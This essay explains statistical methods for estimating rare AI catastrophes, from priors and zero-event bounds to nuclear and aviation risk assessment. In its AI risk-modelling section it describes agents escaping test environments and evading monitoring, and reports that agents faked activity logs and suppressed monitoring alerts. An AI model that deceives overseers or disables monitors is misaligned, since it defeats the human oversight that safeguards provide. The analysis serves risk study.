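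Suppose 100 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption in some period, and a 10% chance that their people survive if one occurs. About 50 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 5 of the other 50. That leaves survivors on 55 planets, and only 5 of these planets, or 9%, have an eruption in their history. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the probability of the event and S is the chance of surviving it, the true probability is (1 − P + PS)/S times the frequency that survivors observe. This ratio grows without limit as S approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history cannot support any confident estimate for events that would certainly cause extinction.

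Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of a low rate, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose people know of one eruption in 11 periods and compare an eruption probability of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11. This record is about 72 times as likely at the lower probability. The chance of surviving the one eruption is 10% in both cases, so it does not affect the comparison, and the observed frequency remains a good guide to the probability. The factor of 5.5 instead describes how few eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know that the probability is 1/2.

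The anthropic shadow is often compared to a fishing net with six-inch holes, which catches no small fish however many are in the pond. Thomas objects that the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on the number of small fish, whereas a species' survival does depend on how often it faces lethal disasters. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from safety and could know the same history as a human survivor. He sees no reason for the two to reach different estimates.

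His argument depends on a disputed view about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance, and he expects disagreement about it. But Thomas's reply seems right that survival is part of the evidence and that the 5.5-fold correction leaves out what survival implies about the rate.

For most AI catastrophes the dispute makes no difference. An event that killed 60 people or caused $2 billion in damage would leave billions of people able to record it, so S and the ratio are both practically 1. Observer selection could matter only for AI disasters that would kill everyone, or so many people that nobody kept records. If the shadow is real, a clean record provides no evidence about the rate of such disasters. Little evidence would be lost, because even at face value the 15 clean developer-years in the invented example only count against rates above about one extinction a year.

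## Combining a prior with zero or a few events

The upper bounds so far are based only on the record and do not distinguish among the rates below them. An analyst may have good reasons to find some of those rates more plausible than others, and a prior can include those reasons. But with zero or one event in the record, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

### The gamma–Poisson update

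For a Poisson rate, statisticians usually choose the prior from the gamma family, a set of distributions over positive numbers with two settings, a and b. The density of Gamma(a, b) at a rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. If k events occur in exposure T, the likelihood is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + T)λ)

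The posterior is also a gamma distribution, Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *T*). The update adds the observed events *k* to *a* and the observed exposure *T* to *b*, as if the prior were an earlier record of *a* events in exposure *b*. In the invented example, a Gamma(1, 50) prior has a mean of 0.02 catastrophes per developer-year. Observing 15 developer-years without a catastrophe lowers the mean only to 1/65, or about 0.015, because the prior counts as 50 developer-years of exposure.

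Setting b to zero removes the imagined exposure. The uniform prior, Gamma(1, 0), treats all rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Gamma(0.5, 0), acts like half an event in no exposure. The rule used to derive the Jeffreys prior gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with the rate or with the average time between events. The uniform prior does not, because a prior that is flat over rates is not flat over the average time between events. Both priors have infinite total weight, so neither is a true probability distribution, but both give a proper posterior once there is some exposure.

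| Prior | Catastrophes in the invented 15 developer-years | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% credible upper bound | Chance of at least one next year (five developers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | Gamma(1, 15) | 0.067 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Jeffreys | 0 | Gamma(0.5, 15) | 0.033 | 0.13 | 13% |
| Uniform | 1 | Gamma(2, 15) | 0.133 | 0.32 | 44% |
| Jeffreys | 1 | Gamma(1.5, 15) | 0.100 | 0.26 | 35% |

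The last column gives the chance of a catastrophe, averaged over all the rates in the posterior. For a Gamma(A, B) posterior, the chance of no event in a further exposure t is [B/(B + t)]^A, which here is 0.75^A.

The uniform prior gives the same upper bounds as the confidence method, 0.20 and 0.32, and the two methods' bounds are equal for any number of events. Someone who considered all rates equally plausible beforehand can therefore read the rule of three as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/T.

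With the exposure unchanged, one event triples the Jeffreys mean, because a goes from 0.5 to 1.5, but only doubles the uniform mean, because a goes from 1 to 2. In both cases the event adds 1/15, or 0.067, to the mean. The relative increase is larger under the Jeffreys prior because the mean starts lower, and under a Gamma(0.1, 0) prior the mean would rise by a factor of 11. A claim that the first catastrophe had "tripled the risk" would therefore depend heavily on the choice of prior.

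### Why no weak prior is neutral

With plenty of data, the choice between weak priors hardly matters. After 100 events, the posterior means under the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by about half a percent. After zero events, they differ by a factor of two, and statisticians disagree about which prior to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, showed that among the common weak priors for a probability, only the uniform and Zellner priors agree with the rule of three. They favour the uniform prior. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics for detectors that register no counts, and then compared several uniform and reference priors.

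Tuyl and colleagues also criticise the use of 3 as an upper limit for the number of events in future trials. A forecast has to allow for chance in the future count as well as uncertainty about the rate. In the invented example, the uniform prior gives a 1 in 16 chance (just over 6%) of four or more catastrophes in another 15 developer-years, so 3 is slightly too low for a 95% limit.

Laplace's rule of succession comes from a uniform prior on the probability of an outcome in a single trial. As *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, if n trials have all had the same outcome, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. If each year counts as a trial, three years without a catastrophe would give a 1 in 5 chance of one in the fourth.

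That figure depends on the length of a trial. After n clean trials, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m will also be clean. If each of the 15 developer-years is a trial, the chance of a catastrophe in the next five developer-years is 24%, compared with 20% when each calendar year is a trial. As trials get shorter, the chance approaches 25%, the figure from the gamma–Poisson update with a uniform prior. The range is narrow here, but it comes from applying one supposedly neutral rule to the same record.

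### A prior with a chosen average

An engineer may know the average failure rate of a type of pump across the industry without knowing how the pumps at one plant compare. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a prior for this situation, called the constrained noninformative prior. The analyst sets its mean, and the prior is otherwise as close as possible to the Jeffreys prior. For a Poisson rate with prior mean μ, it is Gamma(0.5, 1/(2μ)).

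Suppose an analyst in the invented example chooses a prior mean of 0.01 catastrophes per developer-year. The prior is then Gamma(0.5, 50), and observing no catastrophes in 15 developer-years lowers the mean to 0.0077. One catastrophe would have raised it to 0.023, and three to 0.054. The raw rate for three catastrophes would be 0.2, almost four times the posterior mean. The posterior mean is so much lower because the prior assigns a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 to rates above 0.2.

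*Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010), a paper on probabilistic safety assessment, criticises this behaviour. In its example, a pump has a prior average of one failure per 1,000 attempts to start it. If it then failed 25 times in 50 attempts, its estimated failure probability would be only about 5% with the constrained prior, but 50% with the Jeffreys prior.

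One of several alternatives is a mixture prior that gives a 99% probability that the pump is in good condition and a 1% probability that it is degraded and fails ten times as often as average. After 10 failures in 50 attempts, the mixture gives a failure probability of about 6%, compared with 2% for the constrained prior and 21% for the Jeffreys prior. Another alternative, based on the Cauchy distribution, has much heavier tails, so it gives more probability to extreme values. This prior still limits how far the data move the estimate when there are no failures or only one, but from the second failure on, the estimate depends mainly on the data.

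For AI catastrophes, the heavy-tailed prior seems better. The pump's average rests on experience with similar pumps, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier developers. An analyst's figure of 0.01 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so two or three catastrophes should be enough to override it.

### Informative priors and the cost of caution

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for going further and using all available knowledge. Their example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients.

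The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. A uniform prior gives almost the same bound, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.1%. Other symmetric priors that put even more weight near 0 and 1 can give bounds arbitrarily close to zero. Before any data, all these priors imply an even chance that the new agent seriously harms more than half of patients, which no radiologist would believe.

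Winkler and colleagues instead set the prior mean for the new agent's risk at 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and assume a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below five times that. A beta distribution, used for probabilities as the gamma is for rates, matches both judgments if it is equivalent to seeing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 cases without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper bound to 0.11%. When they kept the prior mean at 0.15% and varied the number of imagined patients from 1 to 5,000, the upper bound never exceeded 0.4%, less than a quarter of the bound from the rule of three.

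Their fitted prior puts a great deal of probability near zero because its imagined count is only 0.042. Before any data, it gives a better than even chance that the new agent harms fewer than one patient in 500 million, although the old one harms about one in 670. The prior also makes the estimate very sensitive to a single event. One reaction among the 167 patients would have left the mean about 25 times higher than no reaction did. An analyst who fits a prior to an average and an upper limit should also check what it implies about very low rates and how much one event would change the estimate.

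Their other example shows a danger of deliberate caution. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder she tested positive for affects about one baby in 250,000, so the chance that she had it depended on how often the test gives false positives.

With the false positive rate at the rule of three's upper bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance that Casey had the disorder is just under 2%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback consulted medical experts and chose a prior equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding the 13,000 negatives gives an average rate of 1 in 14,000, which makes her chance of having the disorder 5.3%, about three times as high. Using the upper bound was not cautious, because overstating the test's error rate made a serious illness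 look less likely.

A regulator who uses an upper bound as the baseline could overestimate the effect of an AI safety rule. Suppose the baseline is the bound of 0.2 catastrophes per developer-year, and 15 more developer-years pass without a catastrophe after the rule is introduced. The expected number at the baseline rate is three, so the rule appears to have prevented three catastrophes. With the Jeffreys mean as the baseline, the expected number is only 0.5, and the absence of catastrophes is much weaker evidence that the rule worked.

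Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting an honest prior and the full posterior, and applying caution only when making the decision. This is good advice when the prior has a sound basis, such as the known reaction rate of a similar product in the contrast-agent example. No earlier technology gives a comparable figure for frontier AI, so an informative prior has to come from other evidence, such as experts' judgments. Where people cannot agree on a prior, an analyst can also report the least favourable result across a range of priors.

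### Letting developers' records inform one another

The calculations above assume that all five developers have the same rate. The opposite extreme is to treat their rates as unrelated. A hierarchical model lies between the two, giving each developer its own rate but assuming that the rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the records together.

Milder incidents show how this works, because there are more of them. Suppose that over three years the five invented developers have 9, 3, 2, 1 and 0 losses of control. The average is 3 per developer. If the developers all had the same rate, the variance of the counts would also be about 3, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The actual variance is 12.5, which suggests that the rates differ.

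If the rates come from a Gamma(a, b) distribution, the variance of counts with mean m is m + m²/a. Setting 3 + 9/a equal to 12.5 gives an a of about 1. The average rate is one loss of control per developer-year, so b is also about 1. Each developer's estimate is then (k + 1)/(3 + 1), where k is its own count:

- The developer with 9 incidents gets 2.5 a year instead of the raw 3.
- The developer with none gets 0.25 a year instead of zero.

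Both estimates move towards the average because some of the difference between them is probably luck. Five developers are too few to estimate the parameters a and b precisely, so a full hierarchical model gives them priors too. But the model cannot distinguish a safe developer from one that under-reports. If the developer with no reported incidents doesn't look for them, the estimate of 0.25 is too low.

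A record with no catastrophes contains no information about how much the developers differ, so that part of the model depends entirely on the prior. If five developers have each operated for three years without a catastrophe and an analyst gives each a separate Jeffreys prior, each one's posterior mean rate is 0.5/3, or 0.17 per developer-year, and the expected number of catastrophes next year across all five is 0.83. If the analyst instead assumes one shared rate with a single Jeffreys prior, the expected number is 0.17. The estimates differ because each Jeffreys prior has the effect of adding half a catastrophe to the record, so five separate priors add two and a half.

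The assumption also determines how one developer's first catastrophe affects the estimates for its competitors. If the five have a common rate, the Jeffreys mean triples for all of them, but if their rates are unrelated, the estimates for the other four don't change. Because the developers use similar training methods, something closer to a common rate is more plausible for accidents that arise from the models themselves. Thefts that depend on one company's security may be weaker evidence about the others.

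### Giving some probability to a rate of zero

After n clean trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next m trials will all be clean at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows. The rule therefore implies that an event will certainly happen eventually, however long the clean record. The uniform and Jeffreys priors on the rate imply the same. *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference*, from Bayesian Spectacles, objects that a prior spread evenly over all values rules out every general law without any evidence against it, including the law that all AIDS patients have been exposed to HIV.

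The solution is a mixture prior, which gives the law some probability of its own and spreads the rest over other values. Etz and Wagenmakers trace the idea to articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. They credit the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane with proposing a prior in 1932 that combined a point mass with a continuous density. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes his proposal as apparently the first specific alternative to Laplace's rule.

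Suppose an analyst gives a 50% probability to a catastrophe rate of zero and otherwise uses a Gamma(1, 5) prior, which has a mean of 0.2 catastrophes per developer-year. The probability of no catastrophes in 15 developer-years is 100% if the rate is zero and 5/(5 + 15), or 25%, under the gamma prior. Observing no catastrophes in that time therefore raises the probability of a zero rate from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80%.

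The result depends heavily on the half of the prior that allows a nonzero rate. If that half were a Gamma(1, 100) distribution, which has a mean of 0.01, the probability of a clean record under it would be 87%, and the probability of a zero rate would rise only to 53%. The uniform and Jeffreys priors can't be used for this half because their total weight is infinite, which leaves the probability of a clean record undefined.

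One catastrophe rules out a zero rate. With the Gamma(1, 5) prior, after the clean record, there is an 80% probability that the rate is zero and the mean is 0.05 otherwise, so the overall mean is 0.01. If one catastrophe had occurred, the mean would be 0.1, ten times as high. Someone who thinks a catastrophe may be impossible should therefore be ready to raise their estimate sharply after one occurs.

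A rate of exactly zero makes sense for systems too weak to cause a catastrophe but is harder to defend for agents that have already broken into outside companies. An analyst could instead put the same probability on a very small rate and get almost the same numbers. Either way, the 80% applies only to the systems in the record.

### When a clean record cannot choose between theories

One objection to all these calculations is that evidence never outweighs the prior when a catastrophe is unprecedented. Suppose one person expects disaster once AI systems are capable enough to escape human control, and another expects institutions to keep such systems safe. Both predict no catastrophe before that point, so a year without one is equally likely under either view and does not change their disagreement.

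The objection calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it as evidence accumulates. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical in this sense, even for people who have never seen such an impact, because they agree on how orbits work, and telescopes keep supplying relevant data. On this view, the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical because people disagree about the mechanism, so a precise percentage mostly reflects the framework used to produce it.

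The likelihood ratio, the probability of the record under one theory divided by its probability under the other, is a way to test this. For two constant rates, the ratio for a clean record is e^d, where d is the difference between the numbers of events that they predict. It takes a difference of three expected events to reach a ratio of 20. In the invented example, the ratios for four pairs of theories are:

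| Theories about the 15 developer-years | Probability of a clean record under each | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0.01 or of 0.2 | 86% and 5% | 17 |
| Rate of 0.01 or of 0.02 | 86% and 74% | 1.2 |
| Never dangerous, or dangerous only above a capability level not yet reached | 100% and 100% | 1 |
| Never dangerous, or dangerous (at a rate of 0.2) above a level that had a 50% chance of having been passed before the record began | 100% and 52% | 1.9 |

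The objection is right about the third row. No number of years without an incident below the threshold can show what happens above it, so those years leave the prior for that question unchanged. The objection is wrong about catastrophes in general, because the theories in the first row make very different predictions about the same period. The theories in the second row disagree about the current rate, but by too little for 15 developer-years of data to distinguish them. More developer-years would help.

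A clean record is not the only evidence. Researchers can also study how AI systems work, how they behave in tests and how companies respond to failures, just as astronomers who had never seen an impact could still work out what an approaching meteor would do. But people with different frameworks may read the same finding in opposite ways. If a new model discovers thousands of software flaws, one person may conclude that it makes attacks more dangerous and another that it improves defence. As such findings accumulate, their views could move further apart.

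The same evidence can move two people in opposite directions only if they disagree about what each theory predicts. If they agree on how probable a finding is under both theories, it must shift their odds by the same factor, wherever they started. They should therefore settle these predictions before the evidence arrives. The objection comes with a similar proposal, that rivals should agree in advance on events that would precede a catastrophe and on what each would mean.

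Part of the objection concerns how to define the event. No one could ever confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", a common description of existential catastrophe, because a recovery could always come later. SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage don't have this problem, although people may still dispute how much an AI system contributed.

More frequent events can help distinguish between theories when a record without catastrophes cannot. Suppose the two people agree that, for the next generation of models, the safe theory predicts 2 losses of control per million agent-hours and the dangerous theory predicts 10. If the logs then show 9 losses of control in a million agent-hours, and these are independent events, that count is about 650 times as likely under the dangerous theory as under the safe one. How much this changes their estimates of the catastrophe rate depends on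 how strong a link they had agreed to assume between that rate and the rate of losses of control.

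## Building a rate from parts, as nuclear and aviation regulators do

Even if an accident has never happened, the smaller failures that could cause it can provide evidence for a prior. Reactor cores rarely melt, but pumps, valves and power supplies fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines these rates into an estimated rate for the whole accident.

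### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Suppose that an invented reactor loses its normal cooling 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. It has two backup pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and the core melts only if both fail. Multiplying along each path gives its rate per year:

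| Path after cooling is lost | Pumps fail independently | Second pump fails 1 time in 10 once the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| First pump works | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| First fails, second works | 0.00099 | 0.0009 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The rate of core melt is 1 in 100,000 a year if pump failures are independent and 1 in 10,000 a year if they are not.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and it can supply the figure of 1 in 100 for each pump. Suppose a pump fails if it doesn't start (5 times in 1,000), if its valve sticks (4 in 1,000) or if it has no electricity. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an "or" gate, where small probabilities can be added. The pump has no electricity only if the grid supply is down (1 time in 20) and the diesel generator also fails (1 in 50). These two failures meet at an "and" gate, where independent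 probabilities multiply, here to 1 in 1,000. The three causes of pump failure add up to 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100.

The same tree shows how the pumps could fail together. If they share a grid connection and a generator, losing electricity stops both. With this shared supply, both pumps fail about 1.08 times in 1,000, and losing electricity accounts for 1 of that 1.08. When the first pump fails, the second also fails just over 1 time in 10. A third pump on the same supply would barely help, because losing electricity would stop it too.

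This method is useful because the parts are much easier to test than the whole. By the rule of three, 300 test starts of a pump without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. Directly supporting a core melt rate of at most 1 in 100,000 a year would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt.

The result is less certain than any of its inputs. If each of the three numbers in the event tree could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 7. If one team was too optimistic by a factor of 3 on all three numbers, the result is off by a factor of 27.

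### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first large application of these trees was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, which took three years and about $4 million. US plants of the type he studied had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record alone gives a 95% upper bound of about one core melt per 67 reactor-years. The study estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty factor of five in either direction. Because this estimate was about 300 times lower than the bound, nearly all the support for it came from the trees and their inputs.

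Some of those inputs, such as failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, were measured, though much of the data came from outside the nuclear industry. Engineers used their judgement where data were missing. Regulators later used formal surveys of experts for some inputs, such as the frequency of pipe breaks. Human behaviour was especially hard to quantify. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant risk studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. But WASH-1400 also left out operators' ability to improvise their way out of trouble, which made its estimate too high.

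The study's executive summary drew much of the criticism. It gave 100 reactors a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident killing 1,000 or more people, the same chance it gave for a meteorite killing that many. In 1977, the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound. They could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the uncertainty this added.

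Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to find weak points and compare accident paths, and trusting absolute probabilities only where there were enough data. One of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted the method could ever give high confidence in a core melt rate well below the limit set by experience.

The Commission partly rejected the study in 1979, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A later official recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history. Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. WASH-1400 had ranked small coolant leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, and Lewis's group had complained that the Commission's priorities did not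 reflect this. The accident restored the study's reputation. It was good evidence that the trees had identified important accident paths, but did not confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators set a target and then ask the manufacturer to show that its design meets it. Under US rule 25.1309, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as about one in a billion per flight hour.

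The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from accident statistics and an assumed number of failure conditions. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused around 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour.

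The starting figure is uncertain. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts the 1970s rate at about four accidents per million hours, which would make the target a fourfold improvement instead of a continuation of past performance. The figure of 100 such conditions is also an assumption, and an aircraft with 1,000 of them, each just meeting the standard, could have a system-caused accident every million hours.

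Butler and Finelli's calculation for flight software showed that testing alone cannot demonstrate a rate this low. The rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, therefore requires compliance to be shown by analysis, with tests where necessary. One approach in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), the first circular on how to comply, is to start from an unwanted event and ask "how could it happen". In this approach, known as a fault tree, the manufacturer finds the combinations of failures that would cause the event and adds up their probabilities for an average flight. The total is then divided by the flight's length, as MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* describes.

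Suppose an aircraft is lost only if two independent parts both fail, and each fails on average once every 100,000 hours. On a five-hour flight, each part has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing, so both fail on 1 flight in 400 million. At five hours per flight, that is one loss per 2 billion flight hours, which meets the standard.

Now suppose that one part can fail without anyone noticing and that mechanics check it only every 500 hours. When the other part fails, there is on average a 1 in 400 chance that this one has already failed. The rate of losing both rises to one in 40 million per hour, 25 times the limit, although neither part has become less reliable. The manufacturer would need more frequent checks or a warning light.

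The FAA supplements such calculations with a safeguard against a part whose failure rate is badly wrong. Under its *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers should assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and the aircraft must still be able to land safely. The calculations can still be wrong if two parts share a cause of failure, or if designers misjudge how pilots will react, as the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Certifiers also assign no failure rate to software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI model. Instead, they require a stricter development process where a software error would be more dangerous.

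### Predictions against history

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, some 3,700 of them in the United States. At WASH-1400's rate of 1 in 20,000, one would expect 0.7 core melts worldwide. The observed number depends on what counts:

| Events counted, to March 2011 | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Observed rate divided by 1 in 20,000 |
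|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 1 in 3,700 | 5 |
| Accidents worldwide (adding Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 4 |
| Reactors worldwide (three melted at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 7 |
| Accidents worldwide, with three smaller fuel melts | 6 | 1 in 2,400 | 8 |

The smaller melts happened at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. None of these three reactors was the water-cooled type that WASH-1400 studied, and neither was Chernobyl. Defenders of the prediction can reasonably exclude all four, along with their years of operation. Critics can reply that someone asking in 1975 how often reactors melt would have wanted them all included. It makes more sense to count Fukushima as one accident, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors that melted there.

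If the rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 4%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's uncertainty range, the chance would be 70%. Ending the count at Fukushima also makes the record look worse. There has been no meltdown since, and the total has reached about 20,000 reactor-years, so the three accidents now give a rate of 1 in 6,700.

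Every count in the table is above the central estimate, and the count by accident is within the factor of five. The Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, had defended the study in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, arguing that its results were probably pessimistic and, if they were too optimistic, were off by a factor of less than 4. There have been too few accidents to rule out that limit, but they don't support the claim that the results were pessimistic.

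NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle were much further apart. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a Shuttle on a given flight. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

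NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The loss rate was 1 in 68 flights, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The chance of two or more losses was 39% at the engineers' rate and less than one in a million at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000. This is strong evidence against the managers' figure but little evidence about event trees, because the managers had not used one to derive their figure. It also shows that an organization can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 about its own system while some of its staff have roughly the right answer.

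### Shared causes

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards at once, such as the loss of the shared electricity supply in the pump example. An analyst who knows that the supply is shared can include its loss in the tree. It is much harder to estimate how often safeguards will fail together for reasons that nobody has identified.

WASH-1400 had this difficulty with control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. Each rod failed to go in about 1 time in 10,000. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If rods fail independently, it is one in a trillion. If the other two also fail in 1% of the cases where one rod does, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about one in 2 million, 500 times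 as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the independent model was too unrealistic to serve even as a lower bound, and preferred to report a range when data were so scarce.

They also described a better approach, which the Commission's staff had taken. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found that the whole shutdown system did not work. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a failed system would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that it would not work when needed was about 6 in 100,000. That was four to five times WASH-1400's estimate for the system. A rate based on a single event is weak evidence, but it covers every way in which the rods could fail together, including those missing from the fault tree.

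In many of the best-known accidents, several safeguards failed from a shared cause. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled several safety systems. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the backup generators that should have replaced the lost grid supply. On *Challenger*, a rubber seal in a booster rocket had a second seal behind it, but cold weather had stiffened both.

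### Accident paths that nobody listed

Leaving out an accident path can only make the estimated rate too low, while an error in a failure rate can make it too high or too low. WASH-1400 acknowledges that its analysis can't be proved to include every path, but says it is unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total.

Lewis and colleagues disagreed about whether the study had missed any major paths to an accident. Some argued that several hundred reactor-years of operation would have begun to produce warning signs of any major missing path, and that the missing paths would raise the total risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The group as a whole was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

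The first argument depends on how much operating experience there is. If WASH-1400 had missed an accident path with a rate of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, its total would be about 20 times too low, yet there would be a 74% chance of seeing no accident from that path in 300 reactor-years. Warning signs are more frequent than accidents, so the Commission later set up a programme to analyse them, but they are useful only if people recognize them as warnings.

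### Risk models for AI

A tree for the five developers in the invented running example might begin with agents escaping from a test environment twice per developer-year. Suppose monitoring misses 1 escape in 20, network controls fail to contain 1 in 20 of the escapes that monitoring misses, and 1 in 50 of the uncontained escapes ends in catastrophe. The product is 0.0001 catastrophes per developer-year, or one every 2,000 years across all five developers. If agents that can evade monitoring also get past the network controls half the time, the rate is ten times as high, or one every 200 years.

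Fifteen developer-years without a catastrophe are too few to distinguish these two versions, because a clean record that long has a probability of more than 98% under both. They are also too few to show whether the tree gives a better estimate than the Jeffreys prior, whose rate of 0.033 per developer-year is 33 times the higher of the two versions' rates.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents faked activity logs and were able to suppress monitoring alerts, which suggests that dependence between safeguards is a serious problem for AI. Unlike a faulty pump, a capable agent may look for ways to disable an alarm that stands between it and its goal. The same skill can then defeat every safeguard, so multiplying their separate failure rates may be very misleading.

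*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies another difficulty, which is that classical PRA assumes engineers can specify most ways of failing in advance, a poor fit for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, the paper found no consensus on the best current method, although the EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling.

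*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) describes a systematic search for hazards. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Test results can inform the bands, but an assessor has to judge how a test score translates into a likelihood, because there are no failure records to derive it from. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, and their judgement is no substitute for comparing the method's estimates with actual outcomes.

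SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has gone further towards numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of cyberattack. Each multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success depends on a sequence of steps, such as gaining access to a network and running malicious code. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links the factors by showing which depend on which. A computer then draws values for the factors thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total.

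The inputs differ greatly in quality. Murray and colleagues took measured scores from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Their baseline, the damage expected with little or no use of AI, combines data on past attacks with expert review. The step from benchmark score to real-world effect relies entirely on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated this effect for one of the nine models in two rounds, with a discussion between them. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates at scale, and one human expert checked their figures for implausible values.

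In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans and were more confident in them. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing experts with language models, especially when assessing the most capable systems, where the two groups' estimates differed most.

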